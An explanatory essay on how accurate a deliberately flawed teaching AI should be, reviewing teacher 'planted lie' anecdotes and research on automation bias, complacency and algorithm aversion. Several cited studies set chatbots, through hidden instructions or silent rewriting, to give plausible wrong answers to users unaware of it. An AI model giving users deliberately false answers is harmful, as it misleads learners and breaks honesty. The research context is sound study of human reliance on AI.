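# How accurate should a deliberately flawed teaching AI be?

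## What is a deliberately flawed AI, and why would anyone build one?

A deliberately flawed AI is a system whose makers keep it less accurate than it could be, or plant errors in its output, to change how people use it. Most people who propose such systems want to use them for teaching. A chatbot that is nearly always right gives students little reason to check its answers, and students who never check may not learn the subject or the habit of doubting. Proponents therefore argue that the chatbot should sometimes be wrong, though it is hard to decide how often.

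Teachers put deliberate errors in their lectures long before anyone could try it with a chatbot. *My Favorite Liar*, a former student's post on the blog Overcoming Bias, tells the best-known story. A corporate finance lecturer, "Dr. K", began his ten-week course by announcing that every lecture would contain one lie, which the students should try to catch. The early lies were obvious, and when students caught one, Dr. K crossed it out on the board and moved on. Later lies were subtler, and most of the class would miss one until somebody stopped the lecture. Occasionally nobody noticed, and the students had a few days to find the lie in their notes. The most difficult lecture of the term contained no lie. The students searched their notes over the weekend and spent almost ten minutes on Monday offering theories, all of which Dr. K rejected. He then reminded them of his promise that every lecture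 would contain a lie, which was itself the lie.

It's a great story, but it's a memoir by someone who loved the class, with no comparison group or exam marks. The author admits that the economics has faded, but says the habit of testing new claims against old knowledge has lasted. Whether the class succeeded depends on what a finance course is meant to teach.

In *To Help Students Find Their Voice and Pursue Truth, Lie to Them*, Lemoine (2018), another teacher, describes telling each new class that he will be truthful 99% of the time but will invent one major topic during the semester. Students who catch the lie earn bonus credit. They start challenging him within ten minutes of the second class, weeks before he tells the lie, but no student has ever caught it. This is also an anecdote, but it raises the possibility that the announcement prompts students to challenge him and the lie itself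 adds little.

The education critic Neil Postman proposed something similar years earlier in *The Error of Our Ways* (1995). He took the idea from Accuracy in Academia, a group that wanted students to secretly monitor their teachers for left-wing bias, but he dropped the secrecy and the one-sidedness. His teacher would open the course with a speech admitting that he is fallible and asking students to let no error pass. At the start of each class, students would report the mistakes from the previous one, explain why each was a mistake, cite their authority and suggest something better. Part of their grade would depend on this. The teacher adds only at the end of the speech that, to keep everyone awake, he will also "deliberately include some patently untrue statements and some outrageous opinions".

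In Postman's scheme, most of the mistakes are the teacher's natural ones, and the planted ones supplement them. This matters because a modern AI makes far fewer natural mistakes on school material than a human lecturer might.

A teacher writing in Education Week's *Letters* (1995) the next month agreed that textbooks are dry and that errors are a fact of life, but still called Postman's conclusions suspect. Berkun later presented the two stories together in *Why Teachers Should Lie (to promote critical thinking)* and guessed that Postman had inspired the lecturer. A reader of that post pointed to a much older precedent in the Talmud, where a teacher says something wrong to sharpen a pupil's mind, but objected that lying to a group is irresponsible without some system for correcting the lies that nobody catches. Dr. K could correct those the following Monday, and any student in the room could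 catch a lie for all the others. Someone alone with a chatbot has neither safeguard unless the designer builds in a substitute.

### Four systems that are easy to confuse

**One approach is to tell users that an AI is imperfect.** Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, gave physics students a chatbot and told them it could get up to 40% of the questions wrong. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they had not made less accurate. Pinhanez (2021), in *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations*, similarly wants AI interfaces to make users doubt the results "in a systematic and deliberate way". He suggests that one of the simplest ways to do this is to expose errors the system already makes.

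One kind of deliberately flawed AI is held below the accuracy it could attain, either by choosing a weaker model or by switching something off. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 scored 73% on their physics test with its reasoning mode off and 85–86% with it on. They had a technical reason for turning it off and weren't building a tutor, but anyone who wanted a physics tutor with 73% accuracy could have used that setting. This method doesn't let the designer choose which answers go wrong. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 answered 5 of the 21 questions correctly less than half the time, but it answered 10 others correctly in all 30 attempts, so a student working on those 10 would have seen no wrong answers.

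To build **an accurate AI with planted errors**, the makers start with good answers and add mistakes. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops that used this method, where 115 children and teenagers built their own chatbots. A separate model graded each child's instructions to the chatbot for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade was low, the software rewrote the chatbot's reply so that it stayed fluent but became materially wrong. The children could not turn this off, and nothing on the screen showed that it was on. The rewriting stopped once the instructions improved.

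The design was meant to ensure that the children saw some plausible errors. But the number of errors depended on the quality of the instructions, so nobody set the AI's accuracy, and some children saw more errors than others. A child might also conclude that a well-written prompt makes an AI reliable, which is only partly true.

(Some of the children had the same idea as the researchers. Of 34 hobby chatbots that the middle schoolers built, five gave wrong answers on purpose and another five talked nonsense. One student called both of his or her bots "pretty trustworthy", including the one designed to be wrong, because they did what they were meant to do.)

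**An accurate AI that argues against the user.** A chatbot playing devil's advocate may defend a position it would not otherwise give as its answer, but nobody has made it less accurate for this purpose.

An AI is deliberately flawed only if its maker plants errors in it or keeps it less accurate than it could be. The label therefore depends on the maker's choice and the available alternatives, as well as on the model. GPT-4o was imperfect but not deliberately flawed when Weijers and colleagues used it in a physics course. It would be deliberately flawed if a teacher chose it for the same course today because it makes more mistakes than its successors.

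### Twenty questions

An invented example can illustrate most of the vocabulary used in this research. A student works through 20 questions with an AI's help. The AI gets 16 right and misses questions 6, 12, 15 and 18.

She works out number 6 for herself, sees that the AI is wrong and writes down the right answer. This makes her suspicious, so she also rejects the AI's correct answers to 7 and 8 and replaces them with wrong guesses. After that she calms down and accepts every answer the AI gives. On 12 she had the right answer but changes it to match the AI's. On 15 she makes a slip in her working, and because the AI doesn't flag it and gives the same wrong result, she doesn't look any further. On 18 she just copies the AI's answer.

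| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of the AI's answers that are correct on a stated set of questions | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Perceived accuracy | Share of the AI's answers that the user believes to be correct | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Over-reliance | Accepting advice that is wrong | 3 times (12, 15, 18) |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting advice that is right | Twice (7, 8) |
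| Catch rate | Share of the AI's errors that the user notices | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Combined accuracy | Share of correct final decisions when a person decides with the AI's advice | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Unaided performance | How well the person does afterwards without the AI | Needs a new test |

Her perceived accuracy was only five points off, but this helped her very little because two of the three answers she doubted were correct. She would have scored 16 by copying every answer.

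Numbers 12 and 15 are cases of *automation bias*, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Numbers 7 and 8 look like *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is better than the alternative, typically after seeing the machine make a mistake. It would not be algorithm aversion if she could get 19 of the 20 right on her own, because then ignoring an 80% accurate AI would be sensible.

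*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. Suppose a check takes a user one minute and always exposes a wrong answer, and each error she misses wastes ten minutes later. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a check saves 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average, which is more than the minute it takes, so she should check every answer and is complacent if she doesn't. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a check saves only half a minute on average but still takes one, so it is sensible not to check. With these made-up numbers, the break-even accuracy is 90%.

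Her teacher may still want her to check the 95% AI, because checking is how she learns, and her calculation doesn't include that benefit. I think the best short argument for a deliberately flawed AI is that more errors make checking worth the student's time.

### The dilemma, and why it is now a real one

If the accuracy is too low, though, students have no reason to consult the AI. Ozturk and colleagues describe how children who trust AI too much are left with wrong information they don't know to question, while those who trust it too little miss out on tools that could help them learn. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, worry that a tutor's wrong feedback may "discourage or even mislead learners", so there is also a risk that students keep using a bad tutor and believe it.

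Pinhanez runs into the dilemma without quite acknowledging it. To support his claim that visible errors create distrust, he cites a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people who had seen a machine err preferred a human even when the evidence showed that the machine performed better. The experiment does support his claim, but it is also a clear example of errors creating too much distrust.

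Much of the evidence on both failures comes from decision aids, where a person uses a machine's advice to make a forecast or a diagnosis. Decision aids are judged by combined accuracy, the accuracy of the person and machine together, but teaching is judged by how well the student performs unaided. Results about combined accuracy therefore may not apply to teaching. The student above could score 100% with a perfect AI and learn nothing, or score 75% with a flawed one and remember number 6 for years.

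Until recently, teachers had little choice but to use a flawed AI, because the available models were often wrong. When Weijers and colleagues tested GPT-4o on their mechanics questions, it got 59% right from written descriptions of the pictures and 49% from the pictures themselves. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) gave undergraduate physics problems to successive generations of models. GPT-4o scored about 85% in classical mechanics, 85% in quantum mechanics and 56% in electromagnetism. On a shorter version of the same problem set, three models from late 2025 scored between 97% and 100% in every subject. Two of those models could read images, and they scored 94% to 100% on new problems that required reading a diagram.

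ChatGPT has also done well on school exams. In January 2026, the Japanese company LifePrompt gave it Japan's unified university entrance exam, and it scored 97% across 15 subjects, with full marks in nine, according to Bernama's *ChatGPT Gets Full Marks In 9 Japan Unified University Entrance Exam Subjects* (2026). It then beat the top human scorers in the entrance exams of Tokyo and Kyoto universities, Kyodo News reported in *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*. AI had failed the Tokyo exam two years earlier. History essays remained a weak spot, according to Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exam After Failing Two Years Ago*.

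AI models still make natural errors. On the physics test that Tufino and colleagues used, which the models could not have seen in training, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% and Gemini 3 Pro 89%, against 62% for students. But on one question about a fluid on a slope, Flash was right in only 57% of its attempts, Pro in 33% and GPT-5.2, with its reasoning off, in 3%. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, tested 18 models on tasks that most people find easy. The best five scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but only 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to get every repeat and every close variant of a task right. These tasks are harder for the models than ordinary schoolwork would be, because the team kept only starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

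The errors that AIs still make may be enough for teaching some material. But 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded were failures to read an image correctly, which don't help someone teaching algebra from text. Errors are also rare. If an AI with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, 54% of 20-question sessions would contain no mistakes (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). Real mistakes cluster on particular questions, so many students would see even fewer. For much school and college material, then, a teacher who wants a steady supply of errors in 2026 has to arrange for them.

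Saarland University's *Fallible AI tutoring* project is building a learning platform on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and will vary both how accurate the tutor is and how confident it sounds. It makes sense to separate the two. If the AI in the 20-question example had said "I'm not sure" on exactly its four wrong answers, the student would have known which answers to check, and the same 80% accuracy would have been much less of a problem. The researchers want to know whether feeling uncertain about the AI makes learners monitor its answers, and their own learning, more critically.

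The university lists the project as active and gives no results. The closest study from the same lab is *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026). It tested a warning that the tutor might make mistakes, but the tutor made none. The team leaves testing a tutor that makes real errors to future studies.

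## Do people stop checking an AI that is nearly always right?

This question combines the claim that people follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong with the claim that they do so more when the machine has been more accurate. Plenty of evidence supports the first claim, but it doesn't prove that accuracy makes people careless. A designer choosing how accurate to make a tutor needs to know whether accuracy has this effect. If students would accept wrong answers from a 60% accurate tutor as readily as from a 99% accurate one, making the tutor less accurate would just give them more wrong answers to accept.

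### People do follow wrong advice

In a well-known 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so expertise reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but didn't eliminate it.

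Chatbots have a similar effect. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

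In the first of Shaw and Nave's three experiments, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 79.8% figure overstates how much the chatbot's wrong answers swayed people. Those were the answers people tend to give anyway, and participants without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. Someone who thought "ten cents", asked the chatbot and read "ten cents" would count as having followed wrong advice, though the chatbot hadn't changed their mind.

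The share of puzzles people solved is a better measure of the damage. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The wrong advice lowered their score by about 14 percentage points compared with having no chatbot. They asked for advice only about half the time. If they did as well as the no-chatbot group on the puzzles they tackled alone, the wrong advice still had a large effect on the puzzles where they asked, lowering their score by about 27 points.

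The result on confidence may matter more for a deliberately flawed AI. People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), even though it was wrong half the time, an error rate few people would propose for a classroom tutor. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong advice. But they had no feedback on their answers, and an AI's errors can make people careful only if people find out about them. In the third experiment, one group got instant feedback and a small payment for each correct answer. That group rejected 42% of the wrong advice, against 20% in the other group.

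Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied an even worse AI. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone was free to decline to answer. The team picked questions that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. (Stronger models got many of them right, but the ones the team tried all failed on the hardest question.)

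In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right, compared with 9% for people who had it. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without the AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, while people who had it rated theirs at 76.

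The researchers then paid some participants ten cents for each right answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for declining. When they repeated this rule before every question, people without the AI declined 41% of the time and people with it declined 8% of the time. The money made people a little more cautious, but the AI affected how often they declined much more than the money did.

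Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Many of them had presumably used chatbots before and found them mostly right, which is a decent reason to expect a right answer about a film. Under the payment rule, answering is better than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with the AI rated theirs at 73.5 on average. If that's roughly the chance they gave themselves, they were right to answer. Their mistake was about the AI's accuracy. (People without the AI averaged only 37.7 and still answered about four questions in five, so by the same reasoning they were the ones who should have declined more.)

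The AI was right about half the time for every participant in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and almost never right in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. Neither team compared its AI with a more accurate one, and Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether advice that was usually correct would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

### Does higher accuracy make people check less?

Long before chatbots, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, tested this by varying how reliable a machine was, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. The classic experiments are in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people steered and managed the fuel in a flight simulator on a personal computer while an automated system monitored the gauges for faults. They also had to catch any faults that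 the system missed.

An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes what appears to be the first of these experiments in more detail. The 24 participants worked in ten-minute blocks, each containing 16 faults. The system caught 14 of the 16 (87.5%) in every block for some participants, and 9 (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants had ten seconds to notice a missed fault and press the right key.

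People whose system alternated soon improved, and their catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block. People whose system stayed the same had a low catch rate throughout. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the second group improved but still did worse than the first.

People whose system's accuracy stayed the same were about as inattentive when it caught 56.25% of the faults, missing seven in every block, as when it caught 87.5%, missing two. The difference was not significant, which the team called somewhat surprising. So changes in accuracy from block to block kept people alert, although the study is often taken to show that reliable machines make people complacent.

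This evidence is limited. Only 12 people had a constant system, six at each level, and an experiment that small could easily miss a real difference. A system that misses one fault in eight is also not "nearly always right". The experimenters had told everyone to focus on steering and fuel, though they also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and needed supervising. Still, if the result carried over to tutoring, a teacher might do better to vary an AI's accuracy from week to week than to hold it at a low level, and this would be easy to try.

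*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) gives better evidence that accuracy itself matters. In its two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. As the system became more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it worse. The researchers also tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions, and found that monitoring got worse with experience of the system. The impairment was severe at levels of reliability the researchers considered realistic.

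Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), which seems to cover the same two studies, adds that people who reported more trust in automation were worse at monitoring it overall, and that the complexity of the monitoring task was one of the most important influences on performance. Following a chatbot's reasoning through a page of mechanics is also a complex monitoring task, so adjusting the chatbot's accuracy alone may not be enough to get students to check it well.

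These results are closer to the situation with current AI on much school material. They also have some support outside aviation. In an experiment with recruiters, those with a better AI put less effort into judging applications.

But another fairly large experiment found almost no effect of reliability. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people watched several automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They detected failures about equally well at every level, and eye tracking showed that they also divided their attention about equally between the displays. The researchers concluded that people by default trust or distrust a system as a whole.

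This doesn't necessarily contradict Bailey and Scerbo, because people might respond to how reliable a whole system seems without keeping track of each part. If so, students might check all of a chatbot's answers equally, and check too little on the questions where it is weak. This would be a problem with a chatbot like GPT-5.2, which was excellent at some questions on the physics test and poor at others when its reasoning was off. But a teacher could perhaps get students to check more everywhere by planting errors in easy topics, where they do little harm. Results from three displays on a screen aren't enough to show that this would work, but a tutoring experiment could test it.

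Foroughi and colleagues also found that people overlooked the automation's misses, where it failed to flag a real problem, about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Something similar happened on question 15 of the 20-question example, when the AI didn't flag the slip in the student's working. Students may therefore notice fewer errors from a tutor that misses their mistakes than from one that marks correct work as wrong, even if both make the same number of errors.

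### Why would people check less?

**Their attention goes to other tasks.** The 1993 paper directly supports this explanation. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, and variations in the system's reliability made no difference. They became careless only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

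A student working on one problem with one tutor might therefore check quite well, but might not do so at eleven at night with three other assignments to finish. A trial in a quiet room could make students look much more careful than they are at home.

**Checking stops being worth the effort.** Suppose an AI has accuracy *a*, a check takes *c* minutes, an error that slips through wastes *L* minutes, and a check exposes an error with probability *q*. Checking saves time on average if

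(1 − *a*) × *q* × *L* > *c*

In the earlier example, where checking exposed every error, the break-even accuracy was 90%. If checking exposes only half the errors, the break-even accuracy falls to 80%. At 85% accuracy, a student would have good reason to check for obvious errors but not for subtle ones.

Lowering the AI's accuracy gives students more reason to check its answers, but making the errors hard to find gives them less. Dr. K, the finance lecturer, began with obvious lies, which showed his students that checking was worthwhile.

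The formula also uses the AI's actual accuracy, but students can only act on the accuracy they perceive. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments was wrong half the time, so users would have benefited greatly from checking its answers, but they were given no sign of this. A designer who wants errors to change students' behaviour has to make sure that students discover some of them.

**People who do check miss rare errors.** Some of the evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target in a cluttered picture, as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

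A student looking for a mistake in an AI's answer might do the same. The analogy is loose, because checking an argument takes reasoning as well as looking. But it suggests that telling students to check every answer wouldn't fully solve the problem, since they might check each one less thoroughly.

Wolfe's figures can also show why a low catch rate means different things for a decision aid and a teaching tool. If we assume people miss an AI's errors at the same rates as they missed targets, we can compare 100 answers from an AI that is wrong half the time with 100 from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time.

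| | AI wrong 50% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 answers | 50 | 1 |
| Catch rate | 93% | 70% |
| Errors that slip through | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Errors that people catch | 46.5 | 0.7 |

If the aim is to make correct decisions, the accurate AI is much better. People catch a smaller share of its errors, but fewer errors get through. If catching an error teaches a student something, the inaccurate AI gives the student over 60 times as many chances to learn, but it also leaves more than ten times as many errors in their notes.

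### Is it a mistake to check less?

It may be reasonable to stop checking an AI that is nearly always right. Shaw and Nave say that surrendering to an AI is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. Most people, for example, rightly don't redo their calculator's sums.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with calculators. It accepts that losing some speed at mental arithmetic may not matter much, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. It argues that language models are different, partly because they aren't yet reliably correct and partly because people could lose broader abilities, such as critical reasoning, that they need for judging information in general. The first reason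 has weakened for school subjects, where the best models now get nearly everything right. The possible loss of broader abilities should still worry teachers, because it doesn't depend on the models making mistakes.

People can check an AI less without checking it too little. A low catch rate is not enough to tell whether they are complacent, because that depends on how much checking is warranted.

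*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to do this for a flight simulation with one automated task. The model rates how efficiently people divide their attention and finds the most efficient strategy, which turned out to be the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than this strategy would. But they became more efficient over time, the opposite of what one would expect if they were growing complacent.

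That differs from the formula above, where accuracy determines whether to check at all. The right amount of checking depends on the task and on how serious a missed error would be. People in Foroughi's experiment looked about equally at all their displays. If the displays were equally busy, the 70% display produced six times as many failures as the 95% one, so giving both the same attention seems wasteful if all failures were equally serious. But equal attention might have been correct if the sampling model applied to their task.

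People can also rely on an accurate machine too little. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present with help from an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. They tended to give the aid less weight than they should have. This did little harm with the 60% aid, which deserved little weight, but they lost much of the benefit of the more reliable aids. So people don't always defer too much to a machine that is nearly always right. However, these participants had to make their own judgement every time, which may have led them to consider their own opinion more than people do when they read a finished answer.

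To show that people check too little, an experimenter would need to set the costs of errors and checks, and record how often people check as well as how many errors they catch. Suppose a wrong final answer costs a participant 50 cents, and a check costs two cents and always exposes an error. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the AI is less than 96% accurate. With a 90% accurate AI, each two-cent check saves five cents on average, so participants who check only half the answers are checking too little. With a 99% accurate AI, each check saves only half a cent, so participants are right never to check. Yet the group that checks too little would catch about half the errors, while the group that is right not to check would catch none.

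The experimenter should also ask participants how accurate they think the AI is. If the careless group believes that its 90% accurate AI is 99% accurate, its behaviour makes sense given that belief, and showing participants the errors might be enough to get them to check. If they know it's 90% accurate and still skip the checks, adding more errors might not help, and the experimenter should look at what else is taking up their attention.

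An experiment like this would still only show whether people check enough to make good decisions, not what they can do once the AI is gone. The film questions, puzzles and cockpit displays have the same limit. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 endoscopy study suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI can become worse at diagnosis without it. A deliberately flawed AI would be meant to prevent that kind of loss, but evidence that doctors lose skill with one AI doesn't show whether they would have kept more of it with a less accurate one.

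## When do errors make people reject an AI?

A student who catches a chatbot in a mistake can reject that one answer, stop using that chatbot, or give up on AI altogether. A teacher who plants errors wants her to reject the wrong answers. If she stops using the chatbot, she can't learn anything more from its errors, and if she decides that all AI is useless, she may miss out on good tools long after the course ends. Researchers call all three reactions "algorithm aversion", so a study that finds aversion may have little to do with the reaction a teacher fears most.

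### People abandon a model after watching it fail

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper of that name by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In the first of their five experiments, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details.

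In a practice round covering 15 students, one group saw the model's predictions, another made their own, and a third did both. All three groups saw the true results. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's predictions or their own for ten more students, with the same choice applying to all ten. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

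*An example data analysis*, which reworks the original data, lists how many people chose the model:

| What people had seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Only their own predictions | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| Only the model's predictions | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

Seeing the model make mistakes cut the share of people who chose it from about two-thirds to a quarter, while seeing their own mistakes hardly changed what people chose. The model was the better choice for every group, and would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Most people who saw both their own results and the model's had seen the model do better, yet even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it work. The effect also appeared in a later experiment where people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, so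 wounded pride can't be the whole explanation.

This model was visibly poor, so the result doesn't show that people will abandon a good machine over an occasional slip. The model earned $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means it came within five percentiles of the correct answer only about 18% of the time. Its predictions were off by 22 or 23 percentiles on average. If the students were spread evenly across the percentiles, someone who answered "50th" every time would have been off by about 25. Success at business school is hard to predict, and people did even worse than the model, but they still saw it miss most of the time during practice.

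They had also expected much more of the model. People who hadn't seen it work guessed that it would come within five percentiles about 47% of the time. People who had seen only the model guessed 28%, which was closer to the truth, so they were right to think less of it. But they overrated themselves, putting their own success rate at 33% when people actually managed about 14%.

The choice made by people who saw both is harder to explain. On average, they estimated the model's success rate at 37% and their own at 32%, yet 77% of them bet on themselves. Some may have rated themselves above the model despite these averages, but many seem to have turned down a method they thought was better.

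In two further experiments, people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and the model made about half as much error as they did. Seeing the model work still made people less likely to choose it, though the effect was perhaps smaller than in the first experiment. In the larger experiment, which had 1,036 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Of these, 63% chose the model if they hadn't seen it work and 55% if they had. This eight-point drop isn't strictly comparable with the drop of about 40 points in the first experiment, because it covers only a subgroup and the task was different.

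Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would keep using an algorithm after seeing it err if its lead over humans were large enough, but they didn't test one that was many times more accurate than people. A tutor usually has that kind of lead over a student. A student who gets half her algebra questions right makes five times as many errors as a chatbot that gets 90% right. She probably wouldn't abandon the chatbot as readily as people abandoned the business school model.

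Feedback also strongly affects whether people reject an AI. In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, people got no feedback and remained confident with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Dietvorst and colleagues, however, showed people the true result after every practice prediction. People may therefore over-rely on an AI when its errors stay hidden but reject it when the same errors are revealed. A tutor that corrects the errors its students miss, as Dr. K could, protects them from false beliefs but also shows them every error it makes.

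### A little control brings most people back

Outside a laboratory, people rarely have to choose between accepting all of a machine's answers and accepting none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested what happens when people can change the output. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a maths test, offered them a model, and told them it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

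When people had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use it. When they could move each prediction by up to ten percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule ten of the 20 predictions, 73% did. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions. That rose to 71% when they could move each prediction by up to ten percentiles, 71% with a limit of five, and 68% with a limit of two. Two percentiles is very small compared with an average error of 17.5, so people seem to want some say in the answer but not to care much how large it is.

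In both experiments, people knew the model's error rate but hadn't watched it fail. The third experiment, with 818 people, came closer to showing them its failures. People made ten predictions with the model, learned how far off they had been, and then picked a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80% kept using the model in some way. Of the people who could adjust its predictions in the first round, 30% chose to use it without adjustments for the second, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its predictions.

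The option to adjust predictions also makes people more willing to use a human adviser. In a further study, it raised the share of people who used another person's predictions from 21% to 41%, and the share who used an algorithm's from 46% to 69%. People may dislike committing to any adviser they know to be imperfect.

A student using a chatbot already has this control because she writes the final answer herself, so the 26% from the 2015 experiment is a poor guide to how many students would drop a flawed tutor. But she can't hedge an algebra answer the way someone can hedge a forecast by moving it two percentiles. The nearest equivalent might be a button that lets students mark a step as wrong and makes the tutor rework it, but no one has tested whether that would keep students using a flawed tutor.

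The best amount of control may also differ between a decision aid and a tutor. In the second round of the third experiment, people who could adjust the model's predictions only slightly were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for people who could change them freely. Limiting changes therefore makes sense when the goal is accurate forecasts, but a teacher might accept worse answers because students need to practice deciding what to change.

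### Many people start out trusting algorithms

In the 2015 experiment, about two-thirds of the people who knew nothing about the model's record bet on it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) studied this kind of initial trust in *Algorithm appreciation*. In six experiments, ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Researchers asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

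According to *Algorithm appreciation*, the preference faded when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of between an algorithm's and another person's. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

Aversion and appreciation therefore contradict each other less than their names suggest. People who haven't seen an algorithm fail often prefer its judgement to a stranger's. They are less keen on it when the alternative is their own judgement, and even less keen after they have seen it make mistakes. Some researchers now doubt that people have any general aversion to algorithms. Students probably start out trusting a teaching chatbot, and planted errors would reduce that trust.

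In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) distinguish the rejection of algorithms that generally outperform people from "softer" forms of aversion, in which people prefer humans in the abstract without clear evidence about who does better. Some students may already have this softer aversion when they arrive. A trial could measure it with a few questions on the first day, to avoid blaming it on the tutor's errors.

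Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti have since offered another explanation, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* People may be gambling on human forecasts rather than avoiding algorithms as such. Human forecasts vary more in quality, so they offer a better chance of an exceptionally good result but also a greater risk of a terrible one. This is hard to square with the airline experiments, where people in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. If this explanation is correct, though, it's good news for AI tutors. Most school questions have a definite answer that the AI usually gets exactly right, so students have little to gain by gambling on their own answers.

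A recent experiment also found little sign that people dismiss an AI for disagreeing with them. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to estimate the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21, then to estimate it again after reading an AI's recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"). Across 60,252 judgements, the estimates moved an average of seven percentage points towards the AI's recommendation. No participant showed a reliable tendency to move away from it.

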